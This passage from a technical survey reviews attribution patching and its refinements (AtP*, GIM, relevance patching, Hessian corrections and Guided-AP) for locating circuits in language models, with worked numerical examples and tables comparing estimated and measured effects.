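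The direction of patching also determines what is tested. Patching values from the contrasting prompt into the original run tests whether the behaviour needs a unit. Some studies patch in the other direction, which tests whether the unit is enough to restore the behaviour. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), and both units are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Patching one unit to 0 in the original run changes nothing, because the other unit keeps the output at 1. In the contrasting run, the output rises from 0 to 1 when either unit is patched to 1.

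### Two forward passes and one backward pass

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every unit and every pair of prompts. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, proposed attribution patching as a way to estimate all the effects together. It has four steps:

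1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store every activation a′.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store every activation a.
3. Run one backward pass from the chosen output measure L on the original prompt, which gives the gradient for every activation.
4. For each unit, take the dot product of the difference in activations and the gradient.

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

For example, if a head's output is (1, 2) on the original prompt and (0, 2.5) on the contrasting one, the difference is (−1, 0.5). With a gradient of (0.4, 0.2), the estimate is −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3, so patching this head should lower L by about 0.3. The dot products take almost no computation compared with the three passes.

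This formula is the Taylor expansion behind the pruning score, with a′ in place of zero. Setting a′ = 0 gives −a · ∂L/∂a, the gradient-times-activation score with its sign reversed. The sign differs only because a patching effect is the new output minus the old one, and the ablation effect reverses that order. Kramár and colleagues trace the formula back to Molchanov and colleagues' work on pruning.

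Attribution patching also has a limitation already known from pruning. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that it gives every unit a score of zero if the output measure is the KL divergence, which is popular for measuring how far the patched model's predicted probabilities are from the intact model's. The intact model is at the minimum of this measure, so every gradient is zero, as in Le Cun and colleagues' objection to the first-order term.

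### How closely the estimates match

Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. They compared estimated and measured effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. A linear fit between the two accounted for only 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27).

The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and they conclude that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But a weak correlation also lowers the slope. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation, here √0.27 ≈ 0.52, times the ratio of the two standard deviations. That ratio is therefore about 1.02, so the estimates and the true effects have nearly the same spread, and the low slope comes from scatter rather than a uniform doubling.

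Some individual edges got scores that were much too high. For the most extreme one, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its original to its patched value and found that the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off. If the output followed 2t − t² as t went from 0 to 1, for example, extrapolating from the initial slope would give a change of 2, but the actual change would be 1.

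In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested larger units on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. They patched the outputs of each attention layer and each MLP layer (the layers of neurons between attention layers), as well as the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output). The table gives the Pearson correlation between estimated and measured effects, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. "Plain" is attribution patching, and "modified" is relevance patching, their own method, which changes the backward pass.

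| Model | MLP outputs: plain | modified | Attention outputs: plain | modified | Residual stream: plain | modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
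| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

Plain attribution patching is accurate for attention outputs in six of the eight models and much less reliable elsewhere. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, its estimates have almost no linear correlation with the true effects (0.006), while the modified method's correlation is 0.956. Neither method does well on Qwen2-7B, the largest model.

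A few bad estimates can produce such low values, because large numbers dominate a Pearson correlation. In GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching clearly fails at the first MLP layer, which acts almost like a second embedding table. It is also less reliable for whole layers, because patching one changes many activations at once, and the linear approximation then has to hold over a longer distance than for a single neuron.

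Attribution patching ranks attention heads better than its lowest correlations with activation patching suggest. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports Kendall rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.72, which means the two methods put about 68 to 86 percent of all pairs of heads in the same order. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads. The one it missed, which detects repeated words, ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was 4.4 times too small.

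Attribution patching can be accurate on one model and inaccurate on another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) patched two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right", and measured the error in the predicted movement. The correlation between the estimated and measured effects of layers was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, which is not statistically significant.

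Some of the worst errors for π0.5 came from instructions with reversed directions. In four layers, attribution patching predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but the measured effects were strongly negative, down to about −0.35. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251, which was still not significant, and hardly changed the Pearson correlation. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a threshold or saturation. The models differ in too many ways to identify the cause from this comparison.

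### Finding circuits with inaccurate estimates

Many researchers use attribution patching to find a circuit, the small set of components and connections (edges) that carries out a task. Syed and colleagues compared their attribution patching scores for edges with Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a slower search that repeatedly patches edges and removes those that make little difference. They tested both methods on circuits that people had already worked out by hand, counting how many of the correct edges each method recovered and how many wrong edges it added. Over the full range of cut-offs, attribution patching did better on two of three tasks, and ACDC did better on the third when it used the KL divergence.

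An R² of 0.27 is compatible with this result because finding a circuit only requires ranking its edges above the others. Suppose a circuit consists of three edges, each with a true effect of 1, and three edges outside it have no effect. If attribution patching scores the circuit's edges at 1, 1 and 10, and the others at 0, R² is only about 0.31, but the three top-ranked edges are still the circuit. In the indirect-object task, only six edges with scores beyond ±0.25 were outside the known circuit.

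Attribution patching's errors can be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports a GPT-2 example in which four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error.

Attribution patching only approximates activation patching, yet it beats ACDC, which uses activation patching itself. This may be partly because the two methods search differently. ACDC decides on edges one after another as the network shrinks, while attribution patching scores them all in the intact network. Both methods are also judged against a circuit that people drew up, not a list of measured effects, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits are imperfect. They recommend using attribution patching to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than attribution patching alone on the Python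 task.

Kramár and colleagues similarly use attribution patching as a filter. They rank all units by their estimated effects, then measure the highest-ranked ones by activation patching. An overestimate wastes one forward pass, but a unit whose effect is badly underestimated may never be measured, so their improvements aim to reduce underestimates. In their tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, even plain attribution patching found the important units with less computation than the alternatives, which included patching random groups of units. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text.

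### Saturated attention

Severe underestimates in these tests were most common for queries and keys. An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position it can read. The dot product of the query with each key is an attention score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values.

Suppose two positions have attention scores of 8 and 0. The first gets a weight of 0.9997, where the softmax is almost flat, with a slope of 0.00034. If patching the first key lowers its score from 8 to −2, attribution patching multiplies the change of −10 by the slope and predicts that the weight will fall by 0.003. The weight actually falls by 0.88, to 0.12, so the estimate is more than 260 times too small. The same saturation gives important pixels saliency scores near zero.

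The error reverses when the softmax starts on its steep part, and the linear estimate is too large. If both scores are 0, the first weight is 0.5 and its slope is 0.25. Raising the first score by 10 adds 2.5 to the weight in the linear estimate, but the true increase is about 0.5 because the weight can't exceed 1.

The first part of AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' improved method, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after it. To estimate the effect of patching a query, it computes new attention weights from the contrasting prompt's query and the original prompt's keys. It then multiplies the change in each weight by that weight's gradient. In the example with scores of 8 and 0, if the gradients are 2 for the first weight and 0 for the second, the corrected estimate is −0.88 × 2 = −1.76, while plain attribution patching gives −0.0067.

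Keys are harder because each one affects the attention weights at every later position. Handling each key separately would take computation proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues rearrange the calculation so that its computation grows with the square of the length, as in ordinary attention. The corrections for all queries and keys together take less computation than two extra forward passes.

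In Pythia-12B, on a prompt whose answer is a city's country, many of the units that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights. Recomputing the softmax moved many of them to about the right rank and accounted for most of AtP\*'s improvement on this prompt. The recomputation does not correct for any curvature in later layers.

Kramár and colleagues avoid a similar error for neurons by taking the gradient after the neuron's nonlinear function rather than before it. Patching at either point has the same real effect, but the straight-line estimate is better after the function because it doesn't have to approximate that function.

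### Cancellation between paths

A unit in an early layer can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers that read from it. These effects can have opposite signs and nearly cancel, in which case a small error in estimating one causes a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is 10 percent too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

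AtP\* counters this with a step called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then sums the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

Suppose the unit is in the first of three layers and its indirect effect runs entirely through the third. Blocking the first layer gives an estimate of 0, because it blocks the unit itself. Blocking the second gives 0.01, and blocking the third gives 1. The combined score is (0 + 0.01 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.5, which is five times the true effect of 0.1. But the unit now ranks high enough for someone to patch it and measure its effect.

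GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results. In Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the ranks of the three most underestimated neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which suggests that later layers cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so only cancellation between indirect paths could explain its low score.

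Cancellation depends on the prompts, so averaging over many prompt pairs makes GradDrop less useful. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP\* for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention units and plain attribution patching for neurons.

Both corrections can still miss important units. To check for these, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the units that ranked too low for individual measurement. If the output changes by about the same amount whether or not a group contains a given unit, that unit is unlikely to have a large effect. They then use a statistical test on these comparisons to set an upper limit on the size of any effect the ranking missed.

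### Attention that repairs itself

A different problem arises when several positions carry the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attention head that assigns weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the first attention score moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays 1. The paper calls this attention self-repair. The output changes to 0 only when the first two scores are both removed.

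The gradient of an attention score vanishes in this situation. Let sⱼ be the weight of position j and gⱼ the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. The chain rule gives

gradient for score j = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Raising position j's score takes weight away from the other positions, so the gradient depends on how much more useful position j is than the others. In the example, the first two positions are equally useful and the third has no weight, so the gradient is zero.

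For a single key, zero is the right answer, as it was for two redundant pixels, and recomputing the softmax would not change it. If patching the first key moves all its weight to the second position, the weights change by (−0.5, 0.5, 0). The output's gradients with respect to the weights are (1, 1, 0), so the exact effect is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. A query, however, affects all the scores together, so a new query can move all the weight to the third position. The weights then change by (−0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output falls by 1, which AtP\*'s correction captures.

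Edin and colleagues want a score that reflects the joint effect even when each individual effect is zero. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), recomputes the softmax during the backward pass at a temperature of 2, which halves all the scores and makes the weights more even. If the scores are 4, 4 and 0, the ordinary weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the gradient for the first score is 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, the weights are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the gradient rises to about 0.015. This is more than three times as large, but still far smaller than the joint effect of removing both scores, about 0.99.

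GIM makes two further changes to the backward pass. The first is to treat the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before each layer uses it. Removing one component usually reduces that size, so the normalisation amplifies what remains and hides part of the effect of the removal.

GIM's remaining change is to halve the gradient at multiplications such as that of the query and the key. If both are multiples of one number, their product is proportional to the square of that number, so the number's score is twice the effect of removing it. Edin and colleagues concede that halving is crude. If a component feeds only the query, its ordinary gradient is already right, and halving it makes the estimate too small.

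Like attribution patching, GIM needs only one backward pass. Edin and colleagues tested it on a public benchmark that disables everything outside a proposed circuit and measures how well the circuit still performs the task. Averaged over models and tasks, GIM scored 2.13, a version of attribution patching based on integrated gradients scored 1.56, and edge attribution patching scored 0.93. The table shows the three cases for which the benchmark also has scores from exact patching of every edge.

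| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of single edges | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

On Qwen-2.5, GIM beat exact patching by a wide margin. Measuring each edge perfectly is therefore not enough to find a good circuit, because the test disables many edges at once. Perfect single ablations are not enough for pruning for the same reason. Zhang and Wang found, however, that GIM usually estimates the effect of a single head less accurately than plain attribution patching does. On a second benchmark measure, which ignores the signs of the scores, GIM was only about as good as integrated gradients.

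Self-repair is common, but correcting it seems to contribute least to GIM's success. Edin and colleagues found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. They removed each of the three changes in turn and scored how well the method identified important words. For Gemma-2-2B on yes-or-no questions, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softmax change, to 0.37 without the frozen normalisation and to 0.09 without the halving. They did not repeat this test on circuits, though they expect the results to carry over.

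### Relevance patching

Relevance patching also replaces parts of the backward pass, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use it to estimate single effects. They take the replacement rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, which outperformed the first-order score when Yeom and colleagues pruned without fine-tuning. They then compute the same dot product as in attribution patching, with the modified backward signal in place of the gradient.

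For layer normalisation, they freeze the divisor, as GIM does. This makes sense even for a single patch when the patch changes the direction of the residual stream but not its size. Suppose a patch changes the state from (5, 0) to (0, 5). Dividing each by its length gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the first number falls by 1. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 0 for that change, because making (5, 0) slightly longer or shorter doesn't change its direction. With the length frozen at 5, the estimate is −5/5 = −1, which is exact. Following Nanda, Kramár and colleagues had suggested the same change for patches to the residual stream, but left it largely untested.

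For nonlinear functions, relevance patching uses the ratio of output to input as the slope. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, multiplies its input x by a factor that rises gradually from 0 to 1. At x = −1 the factor is 0.16, so the output is −0.16. The true slope is −0.08, which predicts that raising x to 0 would lower the output by 0.08. The output instead rises by 0.16, as the ratio predicts. The ratio gives the exact change only for a baseline of zero. For example, moving x from −1 to 1 raises the output by 1, while the ratio predicts 0.32 and the gradient predicts −0.17.

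Linear layers keep their ordinary gradients. In models whose MLP layers multiply two signals, the rule halves the gradient at the multiplication. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, which may be why the gains for attention outputs were mostly small. Relevance patching takes the same three passes as attribution patching, but it requires choosing suitable rules for each kind of model.

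The main evidence for relevance patching is its correlation with activation patching. It did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons in the table, and the exception, attention outputs in GPT-2 small, was close. The experiments did not test the rules one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. In a separate test on Pythia-70M, relevance patching found circuits for matching verbs to their subjects, and these preserved the model's behaviour about as well as circuits from integrated gradients with ten steps.

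Two methods can perform similarly but find different circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared relevance patching with the integrated-gradients version of attribution patching on six tasks and five models. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores for attention heads and MLP layers averaged 0.36. The circuits the two methods found for the same task shared 23 percent of the components that appeared in either circuit. By the same measure, the circuits integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56 percent.

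When circuits were found with integrated gradients, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. These circuits contained important components, but the model needs most of them for many tasks. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

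## Estimating and correcting the first-order error

GIM and relevance patching change the backward pass to suit particular kinds of layer, but neither measures the error in any one estimate. Zhang and Wang add one more term to the expansion behind attribution patching and use that term both to judge each estimate and to correct it.

### The next term in the expansion

Let M be the output measure as a function of one unit's activation a, and let δ be the change that a patch makes to a. The error of attribution patching's estimate is then

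true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of M with respect to every pair of numbers in the activation. If the unit is a single number, ½ δᵀHδ is half the second derivative times δ². Optimal Brain Damage used this quantity to rank weights.

For example, let M(a) = a², with a = 1 and a patch of +1. The true effect is 4 − 1 = 3. The gradient is 2, so the first-order estimate is 2. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, which raises the estimate to 3. There is no remainder because the third derivative of a² is zero. For other smooth functions, the remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch's size, so halving a small patch cuts the correction to about a quarter and the remainder to about an eighth.

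Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the correction divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|)

In the example, the score is 1/2 = 0.5. Despite its name, a *low* score marks a reliable estimate. When the score is near 1, the missing term is about as large as the estimate and could cancel or double it. Dividing by the true effect would be more natural, but that requires the measurement that attribution patching is meant to avoid.

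### Two backward passes instead of a Hessian

If an activation consists of 4,096 numbers, its Hessian H has almost 17 million entries. The correction uses only the product Hδ, a list of 4,096 numbers, which automatic differentiation can compute without forming the full Hessian. According to a post on ICLR Blogposts, this should in theory take as much computation as a gradient, up to a constant factor.

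The method computes Hδ with two backward passes. The first gives the gradient, whose dot product with δ is a single number that still depends on the activation. The second differentiates that number with respect to the activation, which gives Hδ. Suppose M = x²y at x = 1 and y = 2, and the patch adds 1 to both. The gradient is (2xy, x²) = (4, 1), so the first-order estimate is 5. As a function of x and y, the dot product of the gradient and the patch is 2xy + x². Its gradient is (2y + 2x, 2x) = (6, 2), which is Hδ. The dot product of Hδ and the patch is 8, and half of that is the correction, 4. The corrected estimate is 5 + 4 = 9, and the true effect is 12 − 2 = 10.

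On Pythia-410M, this raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds for all components. Zhang and Wang describe computing one product for all the components together and reading off each one's share, but that product also includes interactions between components. For example, if y = ab and a = b = 1, a patch that adds 1 to either unit alone changes y by 1, as the gradient predicts. The combined product covers both patches, so it wrongly adds 0.5 to each estimate.

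Computing a correct product for each component requires a separate backward pass, which takes longer than a forward pass that measures the effect exactly. Integrated gradients has the same problem when it is applied to one component at a time. Zhang and Wang call it infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B because ten points for each of 1,024 heads require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Activation patching measures each head's effect exactly and needs only 1,024 forward passes for all of them.

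### When one step overshoots

A second-order correction can make a bad estimate worse. Let M(a) = 1 − e^(−a), which rises from 0 and flattens out near 1. Patching a from 0 to 4 has a true effect of 0.98. The first-order estimate is 4, and the correction is −8, so the corrected estimate is −4.

To reduce the error, Zhang and Wang split the patch into K equal steps and recompute the second-order estimate at the start of each one. In this example, five steps of 0.8 give a total of 0.86. The error bound falls with the square of K, so using five steps reduces the bound by a factor of 25.

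The steps help when attention is saturated. In the earlier example, patching a key lowered an attention weight by 0.88, but the first-order estimate was a fall of 0.003. A single correction raises the estimate only to 0.02, because the curvature is also tiny where the softmax is flat. Five steps give 0.95, because the later steps start where the curve is steep.

The experiments covered models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the error on the five attention heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks are indirect object identification, completing a fact, and completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

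| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M | indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | indirect object | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | later year | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 |
| Pythia-410M | facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 |
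| Llama-3.1-8B | facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed 82 percent of the error on the indirect-object task. On Pythia-410M, one step more than doubled the error, and five steps left it slightly below that of plain attribution patching.

For a single component, integrated gradients equals the true effect if it uses enough points, so its error should approach zero. But with 10 points, its error on facts was still 63.9 percent for Pythia-410M, almost the same as that of the five-step correction. More points don't seem to help. On Pythia's indirect-object task, the error was 17.3 percent with 10 points and 18.5 percent with 35. Either the output changes so abruptly that 35 points miss the change, or the estimates and the measurements refer to slightly different interventions, in which case part of the error in the table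 does not come from the linear approximation.

More accurate estimates changed the overall ranking of heads very little. They mattered most for heads near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit. Attribution patching had ranked GPT-2's repeated-word head 27th, estimating its effect at 0.174 when the true effect is 0.765. A one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and moved the head to 12th place, and the estimated top 20 then contained the same heads as the true top 20. On the later-year task, the estimates recovered an average of 83.2 percent of GPT-2's top five heads with the five-step correction, up from 70.1 percent.

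The correction also helped on the public circuit benchmark that Edin and colleagues used to test GIM. On the indirect-object task with Qwen-2.5, the five-step version scored 1.76 and, like GIM, beat exact patching of single edges.

### Which estimates to distrust

Zhang and Wang propose running attribution patching on every component, then correcting only those with high reliability scores. In GPT-2, the repeated-word head had a score of 1.32, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3.

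In a test of the filter on Pythia-410M, an estimate counted as bad if it was wrong by more than 50 percent of the true effect. The AUC was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a 70 percent chance of having a higher reliability score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give 50 percent. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 percent of the components and caught 89 percent of the bad estimates, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were bad.

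They also report an AUC above 0.97 on every model they evaluated, after excluding the quarter of components with the smallest patches or, in a separate analysis, the quarter with the smallest true effects. Relative error means little for those components. If the true effect is 0.0002 and the estimate is 0.00005, the estimate is off by 75 percent, but nobody would include the component in a circuit either way. The lower figure includes such cases and also pools attention heads with neurons. The higher figure is more relevant to finding important components, though only the exclusion by patch size can be applied before measuring any effects.

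The score can also fail on a function with kinks. In the earlier example of ReLU(a − 10) at a = 10.01, the first-order estimate is about a thousand times too large. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so the reliability score is 0, which would mean the estimate is perfectly reliable. Zhang and Wang's theory assumes a smooth function. The models they tested use smooth variants of ReLU, but most of the image classifiers discussed earlier do not.

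### Does the error arise downstream?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the patched neuron's own nonlinear function, f. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than that of f, and that the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting estimates with the curvature of f alone gave errors above 750 percent.

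This comparison does not separate the two sources. If z is the neuron's input and a = f(z) is its output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = (dM/da) f″(z) + (d²M/da²) f′(z)²

The first term on the right comes from the neuron's own curvature, but it also contains dM/da, the slope of everything downstream, which Zhang and Wang's local correction omits. Suppose f(z) = z² and the rest of the network multiplies the result by 10. The downstream part is linear, so all the curvature is local, but the network's second derivative is 20 and the neuron's is 2. The downstream slope also differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron, which would weaken the correlation even if all the error were local.

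Their measurements suggest that the neuron's nonlinear function causes much of the error. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2 percent when they patched neurons before the function and 4.3 percent when they patched after it. The layers that follow are the same in both cases. In Pythia-2.8B, the errors were 35.4 and 6.2 percent. This supports Kramár and colleagues' advice to take the gradient after the function, which removes most of the error without second derivatives.

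The claim fits larger units better. A patch to the residual stream passes through no nonlinear function of its own, so its error must arise downstream. On Pythia-410M, that error was 45.4 percent. Attention-head outputs also have no nonlinear function of their own, but their median error was only 4.1 percent, probably because replacing one head changes much less than replacing the whole residual stream.

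Wulff and Cangelosi found that attribution patching underestimated the effects of most layers in the robot-control model π0.5, but their evidence on where the error is largest is mixed. They report that the mismatch was worst in early layers, which would make sense if errors build up over the layers that follow. Elsewhere, they write that, excluding instructions with reversed directions, the estimates were reasonable in early layers and increasingly too small in later ones.

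Zhang and Wang's main comparison omits AtP\* and relevance patching, so it can't show that Hessian corrections are better than either. It includes GIM, which did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. But GIM is meant to find edges that matter together, and this test scored the effects of single heads. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M with a different error measure, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4 to 2.6 percent, AtP\* to 2.9 percent, and the one-step Hessian correction to 1.0 percent. The AtP\* result comes from Zhang and Wang's reimplementation. They list its computation as equal to that of plain attribution patching, although GradDrop should need an extra backward pass for each layer, so their version may differ from the original.

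### Learning the error from a few measurements

In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a different method, Guided-AP, which measures the effects of a few components exactly by activation patching. Each measurement replaces an estimate with the true effect and shows how far off the estimate was. If other components have similar errors, the same measurement can improve their estimates too.

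On a single prompt, Guided-AP measures 256 neurons in a layer. It samples 64 of them evenly from neurons with small, medium and large estimates, and uses the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. It then adds the median error of the 64 sampled neurons to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron. For example, if five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, the median is 0.03, and an unmeasured estimate of 0.10 becomes 0.13. The mean of these errors is 0.124 because of the one extreme value. The median always worked better than the mean in the experiments.

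On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent, depending on the task, compared with spending the same time measuring the neurons with the largest estimates. The reduction was 14 to 18 percent on Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are 1 percent of a layer. The next table compares methods on Gemma-2-9B. Errors are percentages of the total true effect, and times are in seconds per layer.

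| Method | Indirect object: error | time | Facts: error | time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47 | 0.3 | 1.83 | 0.3 |
| Measuring the largest estimates | 1.29 | 2.6 | 1.73 | 1.3 |
| One-step Hessian correction | 1.32 | 18.7 | 1.76 | 18.7 |
| Five-step Hessian correction | 1.31 | 169.2 | 1.76 | 169.2 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95 | 2.7 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| Measuring every neuron | 0 | 125.2 | 0 | 53.4 |

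The Hessian corrections applied to only 256 neurons, yet the five-step version took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. It was nearly as accurate as measuring the neurons with the largest estimates, which suggests that it corrected the 256 neurons well and that most of the remaining error lay in the thousands of others. Guided-AP reduces the error in those others by shifting all their estimates together.

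Plain attribution patching already had errors below 2 percent here, so Guided-AP's large relative improvement was small in absolute terms. Guided-AP made almost no difference to finding the ten most important neurons, because measuring the effects of the neurons with the largest estimates already found them nearly perfectly.

The sample used to estimate the correction has to be representative, because neurons with large effects have different errors from typical ones. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled for Gemma on the indirect-object task.

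A shared shift works only if errors tend to have the same sign. In Gemma, at least three quarters of a layer's errors had the same sign in 43 to 51 percent of cases, depending on the task. This would practically never happen if the errors of thousands of neurons were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

Some of the shared error could come from rounding. Every measured effect subtracts the same unpatched output, so a small numerical error in that output would shift them all equally. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the last step of the model at higher precision. With the corrected estimates unchanged, the gains on Gemma fell to 10 to 23 percent. After they refitted the shift using the more precise measurements, the gains returned to 16 to 25 percent. Rounding in the last step therefore affects the size of the shift but does not explain most of its benefit. The rest of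 the model still ran at ordinary precision, so this check could not detect rounding there.

### Errors that recur across prompts

Averaging over many prompts reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a head's estimate is too low by 0.10 on average, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts. On a single prompt, the random error is usually larger than the bias. Averaging over 100 independent prompts shrinks the standard deviation of the random error to about 0.03, but the bias is still 0.10.

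Attribution patching has a substantial bias of this kind. Zhang and colleagues measured its errors for attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on two halves of a set of prompts. Across heads, the average errors in the two halves had a correlation between 0.57 and 0.81. The heads' average errors also mostly had the same sign. Their sum was 81 to 96 percent as large as the sum of their absolute values. This figure would be near zero if positive and negative errors balanced.

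Such errors are predictable, so a few measurements can correct them. Zhang and colleagues computed the average error of each measured head from 1,600 measurements across 50 prompts. They then added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts, without taking any new measurements. On fact completion, this cut the error of the average effects by 75 percent on Qwen3-8B and 79 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. The measurements covered only 13 and 18 percent of the heads, respectively, so those heads must have accounted for most of the error.

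Estimating the average effects from the measured effects alone, without attribution patching, gave 6 to 15 times more error than correcting the attribution patching estimates. The measurements came mostly from prompts on which a head's estimate was large, so the measured effects were unusually large too. The gradient accounts for much of that difference between prompts, and its error varies less from prompt to prompt.

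This way of choosing measurements can also bias the correction. On the indirect-object task with Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting correction made the average effects 52 percent less accurate. Suppose a head's error is 0.2 on the quarter of prompts where its estimate is large, and 0 on the others. Its average error is 0.05, but measuring only the large cases gives a correction of 0.2, which leaves an error of −0.15. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice as large. On the task of matching verbs to their subjects, the improvement was not statistically significant for either model.

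The direction of the bias depends on the model and the task, so multiplying all scores by one constant would not remove it. When a predictor is trained on gradient scores, the bias becomes part of its target because it recurs across training examples, unlike random errors, which partly cancel.

Choosing which heads to measure requires different information from correcting their estimates. If a head's estimate is too high by 1 on half the prompts and too low by 1 on the rest, its average error is zero and no constant correction will help, but it is still among the most useful heads to measure on each prompt. Guided-AP therefore predicts the size of each error separately from its sign. On the indirect-object task with Qwen3-8B, choosing 16 heads per prompt this way lowered the error by 12 percent compared with measuring the heads with the largest estimates, in a projection to 10,000 prompts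 that includes the initial measurements. On fact completion, the same approach raised the error by 20 percent because the heads with the largest estimates already had the largest errors.

The initial measurements are worth the time only in long analyses. Where correcting the averages helped, the projected number of prompts needed to make up for that time was 500 to 2,700. With only 100 prompts, directly measuring the effects with the largest estimates gave more accurate averages in every setting.

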